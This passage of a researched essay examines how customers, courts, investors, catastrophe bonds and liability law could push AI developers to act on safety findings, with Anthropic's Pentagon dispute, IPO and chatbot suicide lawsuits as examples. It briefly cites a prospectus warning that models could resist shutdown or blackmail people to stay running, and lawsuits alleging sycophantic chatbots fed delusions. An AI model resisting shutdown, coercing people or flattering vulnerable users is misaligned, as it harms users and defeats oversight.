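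### Putting the penalty in the contract

Large buyers can also use their contracts to require an outside audit before delivery, prompt notice of safety incidents, and a refund or a right to cancel if the model fails an agreed test. These terms set the consequences before anyone knows the result, so the developer doesn't have to guess how buyers will react. The invented developer from earlier would fix its flaw if ignoring it were certain to cost more than $500m in cancelled contracts.

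Few customers are large enough to put pressure on an AI developer alone, so common standards are useful. Under FedRAMP, the American federal government's programme for cloud computing, a company usually needs a security assessment from an accredited outside body before agencies can use its service. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to fix what the assessors find. It could also protect people who are not customers, since a government buys on behalf of the public and can ask for safeguards that no individual customer would pay for. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reports by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

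Some private buyers also have leverage. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got about a quarter of its revenue from five customers in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half came through cloud companies. If a few of these buyers insisted on the same audit, Anthropic would find it hard to refuse.

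Smaller customers are often in the opposite position. ITPro cites a survey of 500 American executives, run by the automation company Zapier, in which 47 percent of companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service. Zapier has an interest in the subject, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, a company that depends so heavily on its supplier is unlikely to leave over a worrying test result.

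### What business buyers have rewarded

Businesses have a selfish reason to want reliable models. The Observer commentary *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that the company using a model has to answer for its mistakes. But it also argues that several models can do most office work equally well, so buyers choose the cheapest. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) likewise describes corporate customers who were worried about cost and might switch to cheaper models.

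Evidence that businesses pay extra for safety is thin. Axios, citing data from the payments company Ramp, reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026. According to The New Republic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate had tested ten chatbots a month earlier and found that Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks. But businesses may have chosen Claude because it writes good code, not because it is safer. Showing that they paid for safety would require comparing sales of models that differed in safety and little else.

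Anthropic described safety partly as a commercial burden in the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares. It warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to The New Republic. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so this warning is weak evidence of what customers do.

A dispute over stored data is more informative, because customers reacted to a specific safeguard. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep the prompts and answers of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to look for new kinds of cyberattack. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the company predicted the rule would be unpopular with customers used to having nothing stored, and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow. Customers did complain,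 and OpenAI offered eligible businesses its most advanced models without storing their data.

The storage rule may have cost Anthropic sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers the company's 45 percent revenue growth in the third quarter slow by its standards and attributes this partly to the rule. He also blames unpopular models and a strong new product from OpenAI, so the revenue figure alone doesn't show how much the safeguard cost.

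In November Anthropic introduced a version, developed with more than 100 customers, that lets customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of an attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the conversation and decide what to do. This preserves much of the safeguard and removes most of the privacy objection. It works less well if the attacker is inside the customer's company, because the attacker may be the person who receives the alert.

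The customers pressed for a different arrangement, and got it, because they lost privacy while the protection would mostly have helped the victims of cyberattacks. They did not object to safety as such. A law firm, for example, has good reasons to keep its clients' documents away from a supplier.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American military penalised Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on the use of its models. The company held a $200m Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon had been using Claude under a special usage policy since March 2025, and that September it insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans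 and on weapons that kill without human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, so the second ban was partly a response to a safety problem.

The talks failed, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk the following week. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred its contractors from using them in military work, though the contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

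The Pentagon's case has some merit. A military that builds a model into its systems needs to know that the model will work in an emergency, and an elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide which lawful operations go ahead. There had already been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. But none of this required the designation. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from another company without restricting what its contractors used.

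Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's wider ban on Claude in March and struck down one of the designations on August 27. The law behind that designation covers sabotage by an adversary, and she found that it did not apply to a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

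In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation during the case, calling the harm "relatively contained", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in this case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product's operation, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

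MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a defence system failing to act, because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. Under this reasoning, a safeguard's effectiveness can count against its supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

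Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to hear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation that the appeals court upheld was still in force in late November 2026.

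The dispute's cost to Anthropic is uncertain. The original contract was worth less than 1 percent of the $35bn the company earned in the year to September 2026. The larger danger is that other customers stay away. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed the figure and the company has an interest in claiming a large one.

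Anthropic kept both restrictions anyway. This is some evidence that a developer's values can outweigh a substantial loss, which pessimists about corporate conscience doubt. The evidence is limited because Anthropic took its stand in public, which could win it customers and employees. Other developers may see the designation and give way sooner.

### How consumers responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and some of its users were furious. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295 percent higher on February 28 than the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

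These figures make it easy to overestimate the loss. A rise of 295 percent means almost four times as many removals as on the previous day, but it does not show how many people left, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users. Some of those who removed the app may have kept their accounts or come back later. Measuring the lasting loss would require knowing how many paying customers cancelled and were still gone months later.

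Within days Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the agreement, and the company added wording against the surveillance of Americans. Employees at OpenAI and elsewhere were also objecting, so the change cannot be credited to users alone. OpenAI kept the contract, which would have been much more expensive to give up than to reword.

Consumers may have influence beyond their own subscriptions, because some also help choose software at work. The New Republic reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes individual users as a route to business sales, since people who like Claude at home recommend it to their employers. A developer that loses such a user over a safety finding could therefore lose the employer's business too. But the employer would still compare prices and performance, and may not share the employee's objection.

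## Investors and the share price

A developer's share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years. A safety finding can therefore lower the price if investors think it will lead to fines, lost contracts or a delayed product, even if sales don't fall immediately because customers pay for what the model can do now.

A lower share price makes it more expensive for a developer to raise money. To raise $10bn, a company has to sell 100 million new shares at $100 each, but 125 million at $80, and the extra shares leave the existing owners with a smaller part of the business. Lenders may also ask for more interest, and one extra percentage point on $10bn of debt costs $100m a year. Executives who receive much of their pay in shares also lose money when the price falls, even if the company never pays a fine. Someone who holds $200m of stock loses $10m when the price drops 5 percent.

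Shareholders can also sue. A developer might tell investors that its safeguards work despite having a private test that shows they don't. If the test becomes public and the share price falls, people who bought shares in the meantime can claim their losses under American securities law. This makes hiding a finding riskier, but it doesn't oblige a company to publish every bad result. The shareholders have to show that the company misled them about something "material", meaning something a reasonable investor would consider important. The company or its insurers usually pay the settlement, so the people who hid the test may lose little.

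### Measuring how investors react

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a fall after bad news proves little. Economists separate the effect of the news with an event study, which has three steps:

1. They use past prices to estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market.
2. They subtract the movement this predicts from the actual movement around the event. The remainder is the abnormal return. If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and it falls 4 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, its abnormal return is −2.5 percent.
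3. They average the abnormal returns of many companies and test whether the result is too large to be chance.

The best-known application to safety concerns the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register of American factories' toxic emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency first published its figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the register had significantly negative abnormal returns on the day the figures came out, and lost an average of $4.1m in market value. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

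Together, the two studies cover each step from a published finding, through investors' reactions, to a changed practice. But the second study does not prove that the fall in price caused the cuts. Companies that surprised investors with bad figures probably also faced angrier neighbours and closer attention from the press, and they may have had more emissions that were cheap to eliminate. Some of the reported cuts may also reflect the switch to unlisted chemicals. $4.1m is a small loss for a large manufacturer, so if the price influenced managers, it may have done so mainly by drawing their attention to the problem.

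Studies of cyberattacks, which resemble AI incidents more closely, are less encouraging. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, examined incidents at 119 listed North American companies from 2012 to 2022. The average abnormal return over the three days around the news was −0.89 percent, similar to the losses found in earlier research. This result was highly significant under the usual statistical test.

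The loss in share value after a cyberattack was no longer statistically significant once two biases were corrected. Companies that suffer cyberattacks tend to resemble one another, so their shares move together and a hundred of them give less evidence than a hundred unrelated companies would. News of an attack also makes prices more volatile, so large movements are more likely to happen by chance. The loss remained clear only for some kinds of incident. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3 percent of their value, or $1.9bn, and incidents at health companies cost 5.21 percent. The first bias could also affect Hamilton's result, since all his companies faced the news on the same day.

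Company size also seems to matter. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 reports of serious cyber incidents that companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07 percent between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2bn lost 7.49 percent, while larger ones gained 0.43 percent. Block did not subtract general market movements, so these are not abnormal returns, but the contrast is a reason not to expect investors to punish a giant company for one bad incident.

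However, a fall of 0.89 percent would still cost the shareholders of a developer worth $1tn about $8.9bn. That loss would be far more than enough to make the hypothetical developer described earlier fix its flaw, provided that its managers treated the shareholders' loss as their own.

### What investors know about AI harms

Investors can punish a developer for a danger only if they know about it and expect it to affect profits. Two studies from 2026 suggest that investors pay little attention to the harm AI does to outsiders.

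In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) asked whether investors demand a higher return on shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks. Shen sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and measured how each company's shares moved when one type received unexpectedly heavy coverage. Only four of the seven types produced a usable measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

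Of these, only misinformation had a reliable effect. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, shares that did best when misinformation coverage rose earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month (about 6 to 7 percent a year) more than those that did worst. But the coverage peaked around events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments. Shen concludes that investors were probably responding to how clear AI policy was, and wanted extra return for holding shares that suffer when the rules are uncertain.

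The study could not test the type that covers unsafe and unreliable AI systems, because it was one of three that could not be measured from the newspaper's coverage. Even a null result would not have meant that investors ignore safety findings. Someone who owns shares in hundreds of companies can spread the risk of an accident at any one of them and so needs no extra return for it, but that company's share price may still fall when the accident happens.

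The other study examined what companies tell investors. American law requires listed companies to describe material risks in SEC filings, and they can face lawsuits over misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. They could compare filings from before and after 1,901 of these incidents.

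In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes or to the spread of reliable information. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of the type of risk involved in its Gemini chatbot telling a student to die, but not the type involved in changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent.

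Allmendinger and colleagues used two AI models to classify the incidents and the filings, and checked samples against a human coder, who mostly agreed. Their matching was lenient towards the companies, because a general sentence about AI errors could count as a warning. Even when they counted a warning about any AI harm, 26 percent of incidents had none. Only about 1 percent of incidents led to a revised warning that mentioned the incident.

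The result follows from the definition of a material risk. A harm to outsiders belongs in a filing only if it might cost the company money, for instance through a lawsuit or a fine. If nobody can make the company pay for damage to Turkish journalism, its investors have no financial reason to hear about it. A regulator could make such harms material by imposing fines for them.

Disclosing a risk to investors can improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite American mines, where injuries fell after owners had to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records elsewhere, so investors, or the executives who sign the reports, seem to have responded to their more prominent placement. Disclosures may help less when they are less specific than those records. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research on cybersecurity, where companies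 began to warn of attacks regardless of their actual exposure, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would be attacked.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, nearly a third of the 335-page document described risks. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its models could resist being shut down, blackmail people to stay in operation, or break into other companies' systems. It also warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

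The passages on self-improvement are the most relevant to safety findings. Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors, and it told investors that this could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. It also said that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and add safeguards, which means it might release or use a model before it had the findings it needed.

These warnings are unusually frank, but they give investors little to act on because they describe what might happen without giving its probability or the result of a particular test. They also protect the company, since an investor who has read that a model may resist shutdown will find it hard to claim that the risk was not disclosed. A long list of warnings may also soften the market's reaction to incidents. Jiang and colleagues, whose work Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that share prices reacted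 less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk.

The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger of AI. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the difficulty of making models do what people intend as a fairly ordinary business problem. He also points out that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves itself, and that it supported slowing development only if the whole industry did. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would not delay a model on its own.

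### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. The sale raised about $81bn, or $93.5bn after the banks running it took up an option on more shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check*. The first trade was at $111.50. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that the price had touched $73.85 by November 25 and closed at $121.04 on December 3. Reuters attributes the early losses to a general sell-off of AI shares, which investors thought had become too expensive.

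Some criticism of Anthropic's safety record came too early to affect this price. A few days before the listing, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The most informative day so far was November 30, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values). This was news of a safety measure rather than a finding, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

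Anthropic's shares rose even though a delay should reduce expected profits. They were up roughly 7 percent at the opening (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and 15.9 percent by the close (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.4 percent that day (AP, *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks*, 2026). If Anthropic normally moved in line with the index, its abnormal return was about 14.5 percent.

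That condition is hard to establish, because Anthropic had traded on only six earlier days, too few to estimate how its price normally moves, and it had already risen about 11 percent on the last of them. Investors also had other reasons to buy. The index company MSCI was about to add Anthropic to its large-company indices on December 1, which obliges funds that copy them to buy the shares (EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026)). Over the weekend, unconfirmed rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Investors were also buying shares in other AI companies. Alphabet gained 7.35 percent after a favourable report on one of its models, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

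So the rise is weak evidence against the fear that investors will sell as soon as a developer slows down for safety, but it doesn't show that they reward caution. A finding that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale would be a harder test, because it would remove revenue that investors can see.

OpenAI has no public share price yet. It confidentially filed draft papers for a listing in June 2026 (ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026)). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*), and Altman later ruled out 2026. In December the company was still aiming for 2027, but its revenue was behind its targets, and it had cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets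 in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026)). Private investors can make it more expensive for a developer to raise money, but here the reported worries were about sales and finances rather than safety.

### Why investors may prefer the risk

So far the question has been whether investors notice safety findings. They may also notice one and want the developer to ignore it.

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Suppose a developer worth $1tn can release a model with a known flaw. There is a 99 percent chance that nothing goes wrong and the company gains $50bn in value, and a 1 percent chance of a disaster that bankrupts it and does $20tn of harm to other people. On average, the shareholders gain $49.5bn from the good outcome and lose $10bn from the bad one, so the release makes them $39.5bn better off. Once the victims' losses are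 included, the release does about $160bn more harm than good on average.

The most extreme outcomes have no effect on the share price. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Contracts for computing power add to the pressure. According to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes, Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450bn for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of these agreements. Spread evenly, that is about $1bn a week. thezvi puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800bn. OpenAI has commitments of around $750bn by the end of the decade. A developer that delays training can use some of the same computers to serve customers or run safety tests, but it still needs revenue to pay the bill.

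Investors have also paid in advance for growth. Reuters put Anthropic's value at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. If that ratio held, losing $1bn of annual sales would cut the company's value by about $40bn, whether the cause was a safety scandal or a pause to prevent one.

Altman made a version of this argument on November 17, saying that some things are easier to manage in a private company at a time of crucial safety decisions (askanews' *OpenAI, Altman*). He had an obvious reason to make waiting to go public sound responsible, since a rival was about to do so first. Private companies also have investors who want a return, but those investors can't sell within seconds of an announcement.

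Some shareholders have a selfish reason to prefer caution. A fund that owns a little of every company would lose heavily if one developer's disaster damaged all the others. According to Reuters, the analytics firm Intropic estimates that index funds could buy up to 30 percent of Anthropic's shares by the end of 2026. In the example, such a fund might well oppose the release, but Anthropic's public shareholders don't have enough votes to stop it.

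### Founder control

Anthropic's defenders reply that its legal structure protects it from shareholders who want to put profit ahead of safety. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its owners' interests against a stated mission. Anthropic's mission includes the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The directors can therefore delay a model for safety reasons without showing that the delay will make shareholders richer.

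The voting rules matter more. thezvi explains that the founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no claim on the profits, elects a majority of the board. If the founders want to pause, shareholders who object can sell their shares but can't replace the founders. Anthropic also needs little new money from investors for now, because it had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing.

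This protection lets the founders ignore investors who are alarmed by a safety finding as well as those who demand a faster release. The structure therefore increases the importance of B, the value that the company's leaders place on the fix, and weakens one source of L. Whether that improves safety depends on the founders, whose own wealth is largely in Anthropic shares. The Trust is a limited check on them, because the founders and employees together can overrule it. Outsiders would also find it hard to enforce the duty to balance profit against the mission, because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue over it.

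### Catastrophe bonds

Investors would have a stronger interest in safety if they lost money whenever an AI system did serious harm. Catastrophe bonds, which insurers have used for natural disasters since the 1990s, could create this incentive. Investors put money into a protected account and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes to pay for the damage. Otherwise, investors get it back at the end of the bond's term.

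Some researchers want AI developers to issue similar bonds. A developer would define a harmful event in the bond, such as its system departing from its stated safety rules and causing losses above a certain amount. Accredited auditors would test the system and give investors standard measures of its safety. If the event happened, the money would go to the victims, who would not have to prove in court that the developer was at fault.

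The interest rate would put a price on the risk. Let q be the chance that the event happens within a year and wipes out the investors' money, and let r be the interest on a safe loan. Investors who care only about the average result will accept a rate y if

(1 − q)(1 + y) = 1 + r

With r at 4 percent and q at 1 percent, y is about 5.1 percent. If an audit then finds a flaw that raises q to 3 percent, y rises to about 7.2 percent. On a $1bn bond, that costs the developer an extra $22m a year. Saving that much might cover the cost of a modest repair. The invented developer would need about $23bn in bonds for one year's extra interest to persuade it to accept its three-month delay.

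The developer would pay the higher rate only when it next issued a bond, unless the contract let the rate change with each audit. The developer could also define the event so narrowly that it would almost never happen. Investors might refuse to buy such a bond or demand more interest if they spotted the problem, but they care about losing their money rather than whether the definition protects the public. A developer with a dangerous model could choose not to issue any bonds, so a government would probably have to require them.

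Earthquakes are also easier to verify than harm caused by AI. Seismologists measure them independently, so the company that issued the bond can't hide one. When an AI system causes harm, the developer may hold the only records that show what happened. The bond could give it a reason to reveal them, because investors' money would then compensate the victims. But the developer would have to pay more to issue its next bond, and the investors who would lose money would have a strong reason to dispute the records.

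## Lawsuits and liability

People harmed by an AI developer can make it pay directly by suing. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The people harmed don't have to be customers or shareholders, so lawsuits are one of the few ways to make a developer bear outsiders' losses.

In court, safety findings are evidence of what the developer knew. According to an editorial in DT Next, companies are generally liable if the victim can show that they knew or should have known of the danger. If managers read a worrying test result in March and ignored it, they will find it hard to argue that an accident in June was unforeseeable. The ignored finding raises p, because the victim is more likely to win. It can also raise L, because American courts may add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish especially bad conduct.

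Victims rarely have the developer's test results when they sue. They can get them through discovery, the pre-trial stage when each side must hand over relevant records. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, points out that even a developer that wins may first face extensive discovery into its internal tests and risk assessments.

### What the law makes of an ignored test

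Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A well-known American test, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. The hypothetical developer with the fraud flaw would fail this test, since the fix would have cost $600m and spared victims $1.5bn in expected losses. If the developer had never tested the model for fraud, it could argue that it had no reason to expect those losses. Victims could reply that a careful developer would have tested, but they would then have to show what the test would have found.

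Product liability makes a seller responsible for injuries from a defective product, including one with a defective design or a missing warning. Many American courts call this liability strict because the victim need not prove that the seller was careless. But courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, and they usually require warnings only about dangers that the seller knew of or could have discovered. An ignored test result can show that the developer knew of the danger, and an engineer's rejected proposal for a fix can show that a safer design was feasible.

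Strict liability makes companies pay for harm caused by unusually dangerous activities, such as storing toxic chemicals, even if they took care. A DT Next editorial gives the example of a tiger that bites a neighbour, where the owner has to pay however well he trained or guarded it. Victims can win without evidence that the company knew of the danger in advance. The editorial cites the law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers applied this standard to early aviation.

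The liability rule affects how a developer sees its own tests. Under negligence, a bad result is evidence against the company, which gives it a reason not to look for one. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it looked, so a test mostly helps it prevent a loss it would otherwise bear.

### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming attached to its chatbots. She claimed the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. She also sued the company's founders and Google. According to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, Google had made a $2.7bn licensing deal with Character.AI and hired the founders.

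The federal court in Florida let the case go ahead in May 2025. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. The court also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Neither ruling established that the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

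No jury considered those questions in Garcia's case. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with her and with the families in four other cases (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms. A confidential settlement costs the company that pays it, but it doesn't help other developers estimate what a similar failure would cost them.

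The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They argue, partly from OpenAI's own records, that ChatGPT was a defective product. Their complaint, as summarised in Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, claims that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but the conversations continued. If that is right, OpenAI's software had produced a warning about this particular user. The court may have to decide whether a company knows what its software has recorded if no employee has read it.

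OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death and says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also accuses him of breaking its terms of service, and says he reported having had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11, years before he used the product.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or far too ready to flatter and agree with users (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). Such a warning would be a safety finding, and discovery could establish whether it existed and who saw it.

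On February 3, 2026, a judge combined twelve California cases, including Raine, so that one court could handle the questions they share. His order, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported combining them, and Adam Raine's father had opposed it. That October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected them to be added to the proceeding.

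Courts have not yet settled whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI has called it a "software based service", and product liability traditionally covers only products. If the courts agree with OpenAI, the families would lose their product liability claims but could still argue negligence. National Law Review expects the question to reach the appeal courts before the end of the decade.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

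One of the twelve cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The lawsuit claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss its case as a duplicate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

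Survivors and victims' families have also sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which they say the gunman planned with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information from a chatbot (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims as well (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

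The Florida cases may matter more for dangerous capabilities than the suicide cases. If courts decide that a developer isn't liable when a user attacks a stranger, p will be close to zero for flaws like the Morse-code weakness, whatever the developer's tests have found. If courts allow the claims, a test showing that a model helps people plan attacks would make it much harder for the developer to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

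### Product changes around the lawsuits

Both companies changed their products for teenagers after the first lawsuits, but they were also under pressure from politicians and regulators.

| Date | Pressure on the companies | Change to the product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces extra protections for minors |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
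| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about chatbots and children | OpenAI introduces parental controls and announces limits on discussing suicide with minors |
| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots; US senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |

The evidence from timing is strongest for OpenAI, which promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and introduced them about five weeks later. Engineers may already have been working on the controls, but the lawsuit, or the publicity around it, probably influenced when OpenAI released them. Thubron says the changes resulted from the lawsuit. He also reports that OpenAI relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later, so not all of the response lasted.

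Character.AI's ban is harder to attribute to the courts. It came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the ruling in her favour, but only a day after the senators introduced their bill. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters that same month, although neither family had sued it. The lawsuits may still have contributed indirectly by drawing politicians' attention to the problem. Dates alone cannot separate these influences. Internal documents comparing the cost of a safeguard with the expected cost of litigation would be much better evidence, and discovery in the remaining cases might produce some.

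Lawsuits have had a larger effect in other industries. DT Next argues that they forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to make their products safer or restrict access to them. In several of those industries the change took decades, and many people were harmed first.

### Delay and causation

Lawsuits are slow compared with AI development. If a developer discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, it treats a $1bn payment due in seven years like a payment of about $513m today. Managers who ignore a safety finding may give that payment even less weight, because they may have left by then.

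The victim also has to prove that the developer's failure caused the harm. This is already difficult in the suicide cases, where OpenAI points to the users' earlier troubles. Proving causation may become harder as AI systems act on their own. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a market report. The system creates other AI programs, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave only a general instruction, the developer can say that it built a general tool, and nobody can sue the software.

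Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people who chose them. Its safeguards, for example, would be evidence of how careful its makers were. A safety finding would add to this evidence by showing which weaknesses the makers knew about when they chose those safeguards. But a court would still have to divide the blame among the developer, the company that deployed the system and the user.

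### Harm too large to pay

A developer has too little reason to prevent harm if the damages would be more than it could pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a developer has $100bn of assets and is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $500bn of harm. The expected harm is $5bn. But the developer can pay only $100bn if the disaster happens, so its expected payment is $1bn, a fifth of the expected harm. A safeguard that removed the danger for $2bn would be worth it for society, but the developer would lose money by adopting it. If the harm were $5tn, the expected payment would still be $1bn, or 2 percent of the expected harm. A stricter liability rule wouldn't help, because the developer's expected payment is $1bn even if every victim wins in court.

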